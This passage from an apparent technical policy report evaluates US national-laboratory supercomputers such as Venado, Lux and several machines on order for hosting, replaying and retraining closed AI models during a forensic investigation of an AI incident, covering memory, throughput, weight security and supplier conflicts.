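The processor memory may be more useful for storing evidence than for storing weights. The 87 GB of activations from a 100,000-token log would fit there while the GPUs kept running. The plug-in vLLM-Lens already moves its recordings to processor memory, and on Venado, unlike on El Capitan, this wouldn't take space from the model.

It would also help with retraining. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters fill the HBM of 167 superchips, but about 75 are enough if the processors' memory holds some of the data. The training algorithm's running averages are natural candidates for that memory because the GPUs don't need them during the forward and backward passes. *SuperOffload* (2025) deals with training large language models on superchips of this kind. Venado has enough superchips for either arrangement, so using fewer matters mainly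 when other users want the machine.

The Swiss team's work on Alps is good evidence that this combination of superchip and network can sustain a long training run. But the larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

### The software that developers already use

The GPU in a Grace Hopper superchip belongs to the same generation as NVIDIA's H100 and runs the same CUDA software. Most developers of large models write for CUDA first, and many write only for it. A team on Venado could start with the developer's own GPU routines, whereas on Frontier or Aurora it would have to translate or replace them. The team could probably also use NVRAR, the faster way of adding results across nodes. Singhania and colleagues ran it on Grace Hopper superchips at one site and on the Slingshot network at another, but not on a machine with both.

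Compatibility still has limits. The superchip's processor is an Arm design, while most AI servers use Intel or AMD processors. Programs compiled for those processors won't run on it, as the team serving GLM-5 found. The GPU can compute in FP8 but not in FP4. A developer who serves a model in FP4 on NVIDIA's newer chips may use routines that don't run on older ones, and someone would have to write replacements for Venado.

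Some developers don't depend on NVIDIA. Google runs its Gemini models mainly on chips it designed, with its own compiler. Moving a Gemini model to Venado would therefore be harder than moving o3, which was fairly easy because OpenAI already served its models on NVIDIA's GPUs.

### Protecting weights while they are in use

Two terabytes fit on a single solid-state drive, so carrying a very large model by hand is practical. It also keeps the weights off every network between the developer and the laboratory. Once the drives arrive, a classified machine restricts who can reach the files, as on El Capitan. The accounts of Venado describe no further protection on the machine itself.

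Model weights can be encrypted on a drive, but a GPU can't compute with them in that form, so a usable copy sits in memory whenever the model runs. Anyone who controls the operating system could in principle take that copy. A developer who did not want to trust the laboratory's administrators could ask for confidential computing. On processors and GPUs that support it, the hardware prevents administrators from reading a program's memory, and the developer releases the decryption key only after receiving proof from the chips that they are running software it approved.

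Such a system would block a program that an investigator added to record activations, so the developer would have to approve each tool in advance. A developer under investigation would then decide which experiments could run.

The developer would have reason to be cautious, because activations can reveal weights. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx. If W has 7,168 columns, its outputs for 7,168 linearly independent inputs determine it completely. Someone who saved both the inputs and the outputs of that matrix over a 100,000-token log could calculate its weights to within rounding error. Saving only one residual vector per layer would reveal much less. A sensible agreement might let investigators record anything inside the classified network but limit what they could take out.

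### What hosting o3 does and doesn't establish

OpenAI and Los Alamos have shown that a closed model can run on a government supercomputer when its developer helps. This removes the possible objection that no leading company would let its weights leave its own data centres. But scientists who use the model to answer questions about plutonium need much less access to it than investigators do.

| Activity | Public record |
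| --- | --- |
| Running o3 on Venado | Confirmed by Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Asking it questions | Open to researchers at the three laboratories |
| Review of nuclear security uses, with advice from cleared OpenAI staff | Announced by OpenAI |
| Reading weights or activations | Nothing documented |
| Altering activations or retraining | Nothing documented |
| Inspecting OpenAI's inference code | Nothing documented |

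The published terms suggest a supervised service. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and a developer that reviewed investigations of its own model in this way would have a conflict of interest. But the contract may well grant more than the companies and laboratories have announced, and staff could be doing classified work on the model's internals.

Vox's report doesn't say that anyone changed the weights of OpenAI's o3. It describes the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests as "training data for artificial intelligence", which could give the impression that Los Alamos has retrained o3. But the laboratory also trains its own models, and a scientist can let a chatbot use secret data by putting it in the prompt.

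The two organisations had already used Los Alamos's biology laboratories to assess whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a study tests what people can do with a model's answers, so it doesn't require access to the model's internals. The laboratory's August 2026 factsheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, lists evaluating AI's "reliability, safety, and security" among the things that sustained investment would make possible. The laboratory clearly wants this role, but the factsheet doesn't mention forensic work on a closed model.

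### If the developer refused to help

If a court ordered a developer to hand over a model's weights and the developer provided nothing else, investigators would have a few terabytes of numbers. Files in a common format such as safetensors would also list the name and dimensions of every matrix. From these, a specialist could work out the number of layers, the width of the vectors and the number of experts. That would be hard if the developer used a private format that packed or reordered the numbers.

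The dimensions don't fully describe a model. In Kimi-K2.5, they would show that a layer has 384 experts, but not that each token goes to eight of them or how the model weights the eight results. They also wouldn't show how the model encodes each token's position or whether some layers attend only to recent text. Somebody has to write code that gets all of these details right, and a mistake may produce fluent but slightly worse text instead of an error.

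A team could check its guesses about a language model's code by running the model on ordinary text, because the model assigns higher probabilities to that text when the code is right. The team could try the known options for each component and keep whichever predicts best. I expect this would work for a model assembled from published parts, and a good engineer might need only days or weeks.

A design with a new, unpublished component would take much longer, because the team would have to guess how the component worked before testing anything.

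The tokenizer, a separate file, lists the pieces of text that a model can process, often 100,000 to 200,000 of them, and gives each a number. The model's input and output consist of these numbers, so without the tokenizer investigators can neither enter a prompt nor read the reply. OpenAI publishes the main tokenizers for its models in an open-source library called tiktoken, so a missing tokenizer would be a smaller problem with an OpenAI model than with one whose developer keeps the tokenizer secret. The special markers that separate instructions, reasoning and tool output might still be missing.

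The model is only part of what causes an incident, even if investigators can run it correctly. An AI agent also depends on software that gives it hidden instructions, carries out its commands, shortens the conversation when it grows too long and sometimes passes work to other models. Filters may block some of its replies. Investigators with the weights but not this software could study what the model tends to do, but they couldn't be confident of recreating the situation it had faced. The developer also holds the complete log, which would help a great deal because it records the exact tokens that entered the model.

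The code and architecture details that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires would fill many of these gaps. Getting the code to run on a different machine would still take people who understand it, and most of them work for the developer.

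## Lux at Oak Ridge

Lux, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) put into service in autumn 2026, can hold a trillion-parameter model in BF16 on a single node, whereas each of the four machines described so far has to split one across at least three. Lux is in the same facility as Frontier and also uses AMD's chips, but AMD and the Energy Department planned it mainly for AI.

Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, describes Lux as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The second, Discovery, is still on order. The department announced Lux in October 2025, promising to build it "at record speeds" and deploy it in early 2026 (Department of Energy, 2025). In late November 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live. If a government waited for an incident before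 ordering a suitable machine, the machine would probably arrive too late to help.

### A whole model in one node

Lux has more than 4,000 MI355X accelerators in more than 500 nodes, according to OLCF. Each accelerator has 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of up to 8 TB/s, so a node of eight has 2.3 TB and up to 64 TB/s in total. ServeTheHome reports that the nodes are HPE ProLiant XD685 servers. HPE sells these commercially, so other customers have probably encountered many of the same faults.

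In BF16, a trillion parameters take 250 GB on each GPU and leave 38 GB free. For models with DeepSeek's compressed attention, including Kimi-K2.5, ordinary tensor parallelism puts a full copy of the key-value cache on every GPU. The cache for a 100,000-token log then takes about 7 GB of each GPU's free space. Each 1,000-token rerun from that shared log adds about 70 MB, so one node could probably generate two or three hundred reruns at once.

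Live sessions also benefit, because all eight GPUs can read their weights at the same time without using the network between nodes. Kimi-K2.5 uses 64 GB of BF16 weights per token, which the eight GPUs can read in 1 millisecond. Its 122 all-reduces add 0.6 milliseconds if each takes 5 microseconds, about what Taneja and colleagues measured in an NVIDIA server, so a token takes at least 1.6 milliseconds. Five Frontier nodes in a pipeline need at least 5 milliseconds per token.

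A closed model with five trillion parameters in BF16 would need five Lux nodes. Every GPU has its own 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, which gives each node 400 GB/s of network bandwidth, four times as much as a Frontier node. AMD makes the network hardware and supports it in its rocSHMEM library, so a fast all-reduce like NVRAR should be easier to port to Lux than to Frontier or El Capitan.

Full retraining of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB of memory, which would fill seven nodes. Ten nodes have 23 TB, leaving about 7 TB for activations. If their GPUs ran at a fifth of their BF16 peak, retraining Kimi-K2.5 on a billion tokens would take about an hour and a half.

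Each node also has more than 24 TB of solid-state storage, so two nodes could hold the 33 TB of activations that Goodfire saved from Kimi K2 Thinking. Lux shares Frontier's main file system, Orion, which holds over 600 petabytes. A team could copy a model's weights to Orion once and load them on either machine, or record activations on Lux and analyse them on Frontier. As on Frontier, the team would have to move evidence to the laboratory's archive.

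### Forty exaflops and fourteenth place

Lux has a peak speed of 40 exaflops (40 × 10^18 operations a second) in FP4 and 20 exaflops in FP8, but only 317 petaflops in FP64, 126 times less than in FP4. The TOP500 measures only FP64, so Lux ranked 14th in November 2026 with 220.79 petaflops, about 70% of its FP64 peak. AMD slightly reduced FP64 speed in this generation. AMD Research's *System Overview* lists 72.1 trillion FP64 operations a second for the MI350X, a close relative of Lux's chip, compared with 81.7 trillion for the older MI325X, while memory bandwidth rose by a third.

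The 40-exaflop figure can also mislead, because Lux is smaller than El Capitan and Frontier even for AI work. Going by AMD's peak figures, El Capitan could in theory reach about 90 exaflops in FP8. In BF16, Frontier could reach about 15 and Lux about 10. But an investigation needs only a few nodes, and each Lux node holds far more of a model than a node of either other machine.

FP4 circuits help only with weights in a suitable FP4 format. Lux's chips use MXFP4, in which 32 numbers share a scale factor. Developers who serve models on NVIDIA's newest chips often use NVIDIA's own FP4 format, in which 16 numbers share one, so Lux would have to unpack or convert those weights. Kimi-K2.5's weights are in INT4, which stores integers with a scale factor. FP4 can represent 4 and 6 but not 5 or 7, so converting the weights directly would change some of them. An investigator should instead keep the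 weights in INT4 and have the GPUs unpack them to BF16 as they compute, which preserves the integers and still saves memory.

The MI355X, unlike the chips in El Capitan, uses the same FP8 encoding as NVIDIA's chips. A replay of an FP8 model on Lux can therefore round activations to the same set of values as the original run, although the order of additions will differ.

### Four large models on the previous chip

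Nobody appears to have published language-model speeds from Lux. AMD has benchmarked the MI355X, but the most useful independent evidence is Georgiou's study, which used a server with eight MI325Xs, AMD's previous generation. The server had 2 TB of HBM, slightly less than a Lux node. Georgiou ran four models with vLLM 0.14.1, sending up to 1,000 requests at once.

| Model | Format | GPUs | Weights, by the memory rule | Memory reported | Highest tokens a second |
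| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | INT4 | 4 | 0.50 TB | 0.62 TB | 7,327 (with images) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | FP8 | 8 | 0.69 TB | 0.71 TB | 15,343 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | FP8 | 8 | 0.41 TB | 0.96 TB | 15,944 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | BF16 | 8 | 0.47 TB | 0.50 TB | 47,873 (with images) |

Kimi-K2.5 took 620 GB of memory, more than the 500 GB the rule predicts, presumably because some parts of the model are not in 4-bit form. Two of Lux's MI355Xs have 576 GB, which might seem enough based on the prediction but is too little for the actual weights. A node would therefore hold two copies of the model on four GPUs each, instead of four copies on two GPUs each.

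The figure for Llama-3.1-405B is harder to explain because it exceeds even the 0.81 TB that 405 billion parameters would take in BF16, at two bytes each. The measurement may include temporary copies from the conversion to FP8. The model would fit easily in BF16 on the server or on a Lux node, so an investigator would not have to accept the smaller format. Georgiou calls FP8 essential for fitting the model on the server, after taking the figure as the size of the FP8 weights and inferring that BF16 would need twice as much.

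The speeds also need care because they can include tokens the models didn't write. The totals for Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B include the tokens that represented the images they processed. The main stress test used prompts of 500 tokens and replies of 200, so if the totals for text also count prompts, the models wrote less than a third of the tokens in the table. Even then, DeepSeek V3.2 would have written about 4,400 tokens a second, enough for 3,000 reruns of 1,000 tokens each in about 11 minutes. Reruns that continue from a very long log would be slower, because generating each new token draws on the whole log.

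#### Settings for each design

vLLM stores the key-value cache in blocks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, which use compressed attention, needed blocks of one token, while Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-VL-235B used the usual 16. NVIDIA's routine for compressed attention uses blocks of 64, so the limit of one comes from AMD's software and not from the models. Llama and Qwen could also move part of their cache to the processor's memory. The same option caused an error with the other two.

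AITER, AMD's collection of fast routines, needed different treatment for each model:

- DeepSeek V3.2 needed AITER for competitive speed, but one of its default options caused a memory fault, so Georgiou switched that option off.
- Llama-3.1-405B used only AITER's attention routines. In a controlled test with five restarts for each setting, AITER raised output by 3–5% under heavy load but made the measured speed 2 to 16 times as variable.
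- Qwen3-VL-235B used AITER for both attention and experts.
- Kimi-K2.5 could not use AITER at all and needed a development version of vLLM, because the stable release did not yet support the model.

Two obstacles kept Kimi-K2.5 from using AITER. AITER tried to use MXFP4, which the MI325X does not support. AITER's routine for compressed attention accepted only 16 or 128 attention heads per GPU. Kimi-K2.5 has 64 heads, which gives 16 per GPU on four GPUs but only 8 per GPU on eight. Georgiou chose four GPUs to meet this requirement, later found the MXFP4 problem, and kept the arrangement for consistency. The published speed therefore comes from half the server's GPUs running slower, more general routines.

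All 17,406 requests in the study succeeded, but success meant only that the server returned a reply in a valid format. Georgiou did not check whether the token probabilities from AMD's routines matched those from another machine, which is what an investigator would most need to know. Georgiou also mentions accuracy problems with AITER's compressed-attention routine under some ways of splitting a model. A team using Lux should compare the fast routines with slower ones before trusting any surprising behaviour.

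#### What to expect on Lux

The study is good evidence that one server of this kind can run a trillion-parameter model for hundreds of simultaneous requests. A Lux node has more memory and bandwidth than that server, so capacity should not be a problem. Lux would probably also need different settings for each model design, and an investigator with an unfamiliar closed model would have to find the right ones without a published guide.

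How much faster Lux would be depends on what limited each test. Georgiou attributes the plateau in output to memory bandwidth, which is a third higher on the MI355X than on the MI325X. But arithmetic was probably the limit for Llama-3.1-405B, unless vLLM reused stored results for repeated prompts. The model needs about 810 billion operations per token, so 15,944 tokens a second would have needed 12.9 quadrillion operations a second, about 60% of the server's FP8 peak. The MI355X is nearly twice as fast as the MI325X in FP8 arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 used only about 5% of the FP8 peak, so memory, communication or the software for its experts must have limited it. A reasonable guess is that Lux would run at 1.3 to 1.9 times Georgiou's speeds, if the software is equally good.

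The exact settings probably won't carry over, because Georgiou tested in February 2026 and AMD's software changes quickly. AITER may work for Kimi-K2.5 on Lux, since the MI355X supports MXFP4 and running the model on four GPUs satisfies the rule about attention heads. Before using it, an investigator should find out which values it rounds to four bits, since extra rounding could change the behaviour under study. The DeepSeek settings are of little use on Lux without an exemption from the Energy Department's ban on DeepSeek's models.

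### Keeping a model running

Lux runs both Slurm, a batch scheduler, and Kubernetes, which keeps programs running until someone stops them. On the other machines, investigators mostly reach a model through batch jobs, which end after a fixed time. HPE's announcement, in Channel Post MEA's *HPE to Build Next-generation Supercomputer “Discovery” and AI cluster “Lux”*, called Lux a "multi-tenant cloud-like platform". AMD lists "persistent AI services" among Lux's intended uses.

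OLCF has separate user guides for the two systems, and the contents of the Kubernetes guide show how a team could set up a model. The team packages vLLM and its recording tools in a container, then creates a deployment, which specifies how many copies of the container to keep running and how many GPUs each gets. If a copy crashes, Kubernetes starts another. A service gives the copies a single address, so programs can send requests without tracking where each copy is running. The weights go on persistent storage, so a replacement copy can load them. The team can also make its tools available through a web browser.

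Restarting works especially well on Lux because a whole model fits in one node. Kubernetes can restart a program on one server without much trouble, whereas a model split across five servers needs all five to start together and connect to one another. A restart erases the key-value cache and any activations still in memory, so the recording software should save its results as it goes.

During an incident, several groups could question the same loaded model for weeks. One might test a theory about the harmful act while another looked for the same behaviour in new situations. They would not have to queue between experiments or reload the weights every morning. Slurm is still better for work with a definite end, such as retraining or recording activations on billions of tokens.

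Oak Ridge already has some experience serving models. OLCF offers its users several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, through a standard API. OLCF doesn't say which machine runs the service, and answering requests with gpt-oss-120b is much easier than examining the internals of a model with ten times as many parameters.

OLCF plans to adjust the number of nodes under each system as demand changes. A team that needed more nodes for its service might have to wait for batch jobs to finish, unless OLCF moved or cancelled them.

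### What DOE Moderate protects

Lux, like Frontier, follows the Energy Department's "Moderate" security controls, which allow export-controlled software and data. OLCF plans to add a stricter level, Moderate-Enhanced, for medical records and for information under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology.

The U.S. government rates the potential impact of a security breach as low, moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm). Lux's level is more than enough for an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model that has just carried out a cyberattack may belong in the high category, and even Moderate-Enhanced might not satisfy the model's developer.

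OLCF makes the owners of information responsible for deciding whether it is sensitive and for handling it securely. That rule suits scientists who bring their own data. If a government compelled a developer to hand over its weights, the two sides would first have to settle who counted as the owner on Lux.

Another concern is the other users, since AMD uses part of the machine for development and testing and can bring in other companies. OLCF's documentation describes node-sharing, so an investigator with secret weights should reserve whole nodes. AMD offers to help its partners get good performance, and its engineers could be very useful with an unfamiliar model, but the developer might not want them to see its code.

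Because Lux is unclassified, experts without security clearances could use it, install new software quickly and send error logs to the software's developers. But they would have to isolate a dangerous model themselves, for example by blocking its container's outside connections, whereas El Capitan and Venado are already on closed networks.

### Ten nodes for a month

Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, by OLCF's count, equivalent to 400 nodes running continuously. Half go to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users. ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* defines the mission as a national initiative, led by the Energy Department and its 17 laboratories, to build a powerful platform for science, national security and energy. AMD helped to fund Lux, and Lockwood understands that AMD will buy time from the laboratory on some sort of cost-recovery basis.

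An investigation using ten nodes for 30 days would need

10 × 24 × 30 = 7,200 node-hours.

That is 0.2% of the yearly total, or 0.4% of either half. Ten nodes could hold ten copies of a trillion-parameter model in BF16, or fully retrain one. The investigation would occupy about 2% of the machine while it lasted.

The investigation would use a small share of Lux, but a large amount for a single project. TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026) reports that the department chose the first 278 projects for the Genesis Mission in July 2026, including 87 led by national laboratories and 168 by universities. If they all used Lux equally, each would get about 6,300 node-hours a year, less than the investigation would use in a month. Funding is already contentious. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the programme's head, Darío Gil,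 disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

Paid projects can begin in any month, but they run for at least six months and must buy at least 175,000 node-hours, 24 times what this investigation needs. OLCF has not announced an emergency reserve, so the investigation would probably get time fastest if the department took the hours from the Genesis Mission's half.

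## AI-oriented machines on order

Lux entered service about a year after it was announced. The Energy Department has announced six more large machines for AI, most of which will also run simulations, but none appears to be open to users yet. On 20 November 2026, Amir described Lux as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox, which had the earliest delivery date of the six, was probably still incomplete.

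| Machine and site | Accelerators | Network | Promised for | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Not specified | First half of 2026 | Late; partly installed, by NVIDIA's account |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Rubin | Not specified | No date | Announced; finance not settled |
| Doudna, Berkeley | NVIDIA Rubin | InfiniBand | 2026 | No opening announced |
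| Mission, Los Alamos | 2,160 NVIDIA Rubin | InfiniBand | 2027 or 2028 | On order |
| Vision, Los Alamos | About 1,300 NVIDIA Rubin | InfiniBand | 2027 or 2028 | On order |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Not specified | 2028 | On order |

### Equinox and Solstice

The U.S. Department of Energy introduced both Argonne machines in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) and promised that construction of Equinox would start immediately. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* described Equinox as "being stood up now", but Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* still lists both machines as "in the planning stages". The page, which places Equinox in the building that houses Argonne's existing supercomputers, may be out of date.

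Equinox should suit an investigation very well. NVIDIA sells Blackwell GPUs mainly in racks of 72 with fast direct links between them, and each GPU has about 186 GB of HBM. If Equinox uses these racks, each rack will have about 13 TB of HBM. A closed model with five trillion parameters would then fit in one rack in BF16, whereas Lux would have to split it across five nodes. Blackwell also has circuits for NVIDIA's own FP4 format, which none of the installed machines can compute in. Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's supercomputing business, said that Equinox would have "the same GPU, the same software" as commercial AI. If a developer served its model on Blackwell, a replay on Equinox could therefore come closer to the original arithmetic than one on any machine now in service.

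The department first announced Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA now describes it as having 100,000 of the next generation, Rubin. Buck put Solstice's speed at 5,000 exaflops and called this five times the combined speed of all the TOP500 machines. That is 50 petaflops per GPU, which Rubin reaches only in FP4, while the TOP500 measures FP64. In FP64, 100,000 Rubin GPUs would reach about 3.5 exaflops, based on the rack specifications discussed below.

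At first it was unclear who would pay for Solstice and where it would be built. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported that the department had given neither a cost nor a delivery date. Argonne National Laboratory has since said that both machines will be on its campus. The 200 megawatts reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* would require much new electrical and cooling equipment there.

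In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs on its grounds. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that NVIDIA had agreed to supply GPUs and that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. For comparison, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts new federal commitments to the whole Genesis Mission at just over $5 billion. Argonne's request doesn't seem to mention Solstice, but the size, site and supplier all match. Argonne was still looking for investors nine months after the Solstice announcement, so plans for the next year or two should not include the machine.

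Under the same partnership, Oracle agreed to give the department immediate access to NVIDIA GPUs in its cloud, which Argonne researchers can use in the meantime. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* also announced two smaller machines, Minerva and Tara, for running trained models.

### Mission, Vision, Doudna and Discovery

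Mission will replace Crossroads for classified weapons work at Los Alamos, and Vision will serve unclassified science. NVIDIA says both will be operating in 2027. NNSA, which owns the programme, expects full deployment "in 2027 and 2028". In July 2026 it was still waiting for the first server with NVIDIA's new Vera processor to arrive for testing.

TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin* gives 2,160 GPUs for Mission and 1,298 for Vision. The second number is probably a misprint for 1,296, which is two GPUs for each of Vision's 648 processors and fills nine racks of 144. Each rack has 41 TB of HBM, or about 285 GB per GPU. Eight GPUs could therefore hold a trillion-parameter model in BF16, and about 60 could fully retrain it. Even Veritas, a smaller companion machine with 576 GPUs for the laboratory's own research projects, would have ten times the memory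 that full retraining needs.

The two larger machines have the same GPUs and network, so they could divide an investigation as Tuolumne and El Capitan could, with any secret weights kept on Mission. Both use NVIDIA's latest InfiniBand, whose connections carry 100 GB/s each, four times as much as the Slingshot connections in Frontier and Aurora. NVRAR, the fast all-reduce from Singhania and colleagues, already runs on NVIDIA GPUs over InfiniBand, so it should need little adaptation.

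Doudna, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, will have the same kind of GPUs and network. NVIDIA promised a launch in 2026 and expects more than 11,000 researchers to use it. TechDefused reported that NVIDIA's Rubin racks would go on sale only in the fourth quarter of that year, which leaves little time to install and open a large machine. NVIDIA's *The Supercomputer Designed to Accelerate Nobel-Worthy Science* describes plans to stream data from telescopes and a fusion experiment directly into Doudna, so that scientists can adjust the experiment while it runs. That requires nodes to be available at short notice. An urgent investigation of an open-weight model could use the same arrangement if Berkeley gave it priority. Secret weights would be harder to accommodate because the machine will have so many users.

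Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems* describes Discovery, Frontier's successor, as an HPE machine with AMD's next processors and MI430X accelerators, due for delivery in 2028. AMD lists 432 GB of HBM for each MI430X, so six could hold a trillion-parameter model in BF16 with space for the KV cache. Discovery will use DAOS, which Argonne treats as temporary storage on Aurora.

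### Sharing a machine with its supplier

In a traditional purchase, such as Discovery, the Energy Department writes a specification, companies compete for the contract, and the department then owns the machine and decides who uses it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes an alternative, with Lux as the first example, in which the department and its suppliers both invest and share the computing power. A supplier can use its share for its own development or sell it. The department expects this model to cut the time needed to set up a new machine from years to months.

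The department has applied the same model to Equinox and Solstice but has not published how the partners will divide the time. Argonne later went further by inviting outside organisations to co-fund its AI supercomputing centre or reserve part of its capacity, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). The laboratory also asked for ideas about governance and how to allocate time, so it had apparently not settled either.

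The sharing model has been faster than a traditional purchase, though slower than promised. Lux entered service in autumn 2026 instead of early in the year, and Equinox has missed its target of the first half of 2026. Discovery, a traditional purchase announced on the same day as Lux, is due two years after it. A government that wants suitable hardware within about a year is therefore more likely to get it by sharing.

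Sharing makes the machine harder to commandeer. The department could cancel its own scientists' jobs on Discovery overnight, but some of the GPUs on Equinox may belong to a company that has promised them to its customers. Taking them would mean negotiating, paying compensation or using emergency powers, which the company could challenge in court. Buying computing time elsewhere may also be difficult. LeMagIT's *Oracle AI World 2026* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud companies seemed to be running short of it.

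An investigation would rarely need the supplier's share. Fully retraining a trillion-parameter model takes about 90 of Equinox's GPUs, assuming 186 GB each. Even if the partners kept nine-tenths of the machine, the department would have 1,000 GPUs, eleven times as many. The greater risk is a contract that gives the department a share of the hours over a year but no right to demand particular GPUs at short notice. A clause reserving a few racks for emergencies would solve that. It would be much easier to agree before the investors sign, which may still be possible for the Argonne centre.

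### A supplier with ties to the developer

The companies supplying these machines also do business with companies an investigator might have to examine. *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes a planned NVIDIA-backed site in Ohio that could become the largest single AI data centre. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) describes a 250-acre campus that OpenAI is developing with Oracle. AMD has a supply agreement with OpenAI that could give OpenAI up to about a tenth of AMD's shares. If OpenAI's model caused the next serious incident, every supplier of the department's new AI machines would have a reason to want a lenient finding.

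A supplier is unlikely to tamper with the results. It would have to change a model's behaviour without several groups of experts noticing, and discovery would ruin its government business. Delays and leaks are more realistic risks. An investigator with an unfamiliar model needs the supplier's engineers to fix faults, and they could be slow or tell a colleague what the team was testing. If Oracle's staff administer the machine, they may also be able to read the logs and the weights. This would also worry a developer that competes with one of the partners, such as NVIDIA, which trains its own language models.

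The department could reduce these risks by having only its own employees administer the nodes in use and by requiring the supplier's engineers to sign confidentiality agreements. The investigators could also repeat their most important experiments on another supplier's machine. Frontier, Aurora or Vision would be a more independent check on work done on Equinox than Lux would. Lux has different chips from Equinox, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes it as also using Oracle's cloud infrastructure, so Oracle would still be involved.

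### Why new chips have less double precision

FP64 circuits take up a lot of space on a chip. A multiplier combines every significant bit of one number with every significant bit of the other, which makes 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs in FP64 and 8 × 8 = 64 in BF16. AI developers gain nothing from the extra digits, so a company that sells most of its chips to them has good reason to use the space for other circuits.

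NVIDIA has done this most visibly. Its B200, from the Blackwell generation, can perform about 40 trillion FP64 operations a second, while Blackwell Ultra, a later version for AI, can perform about 1.3 trillion. Equinox could therefore have about 400 petaflops in FP64 or about 13, depending on which version Argonne gets. The announcements mention only "Blackwell", although Argonne's includes a picture of a B200. Rubin restores most of the loss. TechDefused gives 5 petaflops for a rack of 144 Rubin GPUs, or about 35 trillion operations a second per GPU. That is about as fast as NVIDIA's H100 from 2022 and less than half as fast as the AMD chips in Lux.

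NVIDIA proposes to compensate with software that uses the low-precision circuits for high-precision work. AMD designed the MI430X with fast FP64 hardware and sells a different chip of the same generation, the MI455X, for AI.

### Building FP64 from small integers

The best-known method of emulation is the Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It works like long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a calculator that accepts only two digits at a time, one can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. Four small multiplications, shifted into the right places and added together, then give the exact answer:

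12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652.

The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. The software first scales the numbers in each row of matrix A, and in each column of matrix B, so that they share one exponent. It then cuts every number into slices of seven bits. Eight slices cover 56 bits, slightly more than the 53 that FP64 stores. This gives eight matrices of small integers for A and eight for B, and the product is approximately

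AB ≈ Σ 2^(−7(i + j)) × AᵢBⱼ, for all i and j from 1 to 8 with i + j ≤ 9.

The chip's INT8 circuits calculate each AᵢBⱼ. These results are exact, because a 32-bit running total can hold the sum of more than 100,000 products of seven-bit numbers without overflowing. Only the final step, which adds the shifted results, uses FP64.

Multiplying every slice by every other would take 64 matrix multiplications. The condition i + j ≤ 9 drops the products too small to matter and leaves 36. Emulation is therefore faster only if a chip is more than 36 times as fast in INT8 as in FP64. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion INT8 operations a second, so it could emulate at most about 125 trillion FP64 operations, three times the speed of its FP64 circuits. Some newer chips have lost most of their INT8 circuits, and researchers have written versions of the method that use FP8 instead. For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises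 up to 200 trillion emulated FP64 operations a second, nearly six times its hardware speed.

NVIDIA added emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, in 2025. It reported accurate results and a useful gain in speed in tests with materials-science programs such as Quantum ESPRESSO and BerkeleyGW. These programs are close to the best case for emulation because they spend much of their time multiplying large dense matrices. The gain also looks larger on a GPU with very little FP64 hardware, because emulation is then compared with unusually slow native FP64 arithmetic.

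The exact integer sums could also be useful to an investigator. Different chips compute different probabilities for the same language model mainly because they add numbers in different orders, and order doesn't affect a sum of integers. Two machines from different suppliers could therefore produce identical matrix products if both combined the slices in the same way. This would be too slow for thousands of reruns, but it could help a team check that a model had been ported correctly.

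### Objections from simulation scientists

Critics of emulation, including engineers at AMD, point out that it can lose accuracy when a row contains numbers of very different sizes. Suppose the largest entry is 1 and another is 10⁻¹², or about 2⁻⁴⁰. Emulation gives both the same exponent, so the first 40 of the small entry's 56 bits are zeros and only 16 hold its value. If the large entry is then multiplied by a zero in the other matrix, the answer depends on the small entry and has about five correct digits instead of sixteen. Simulations of burning fuel, for example, can combine quantities that differ this much.

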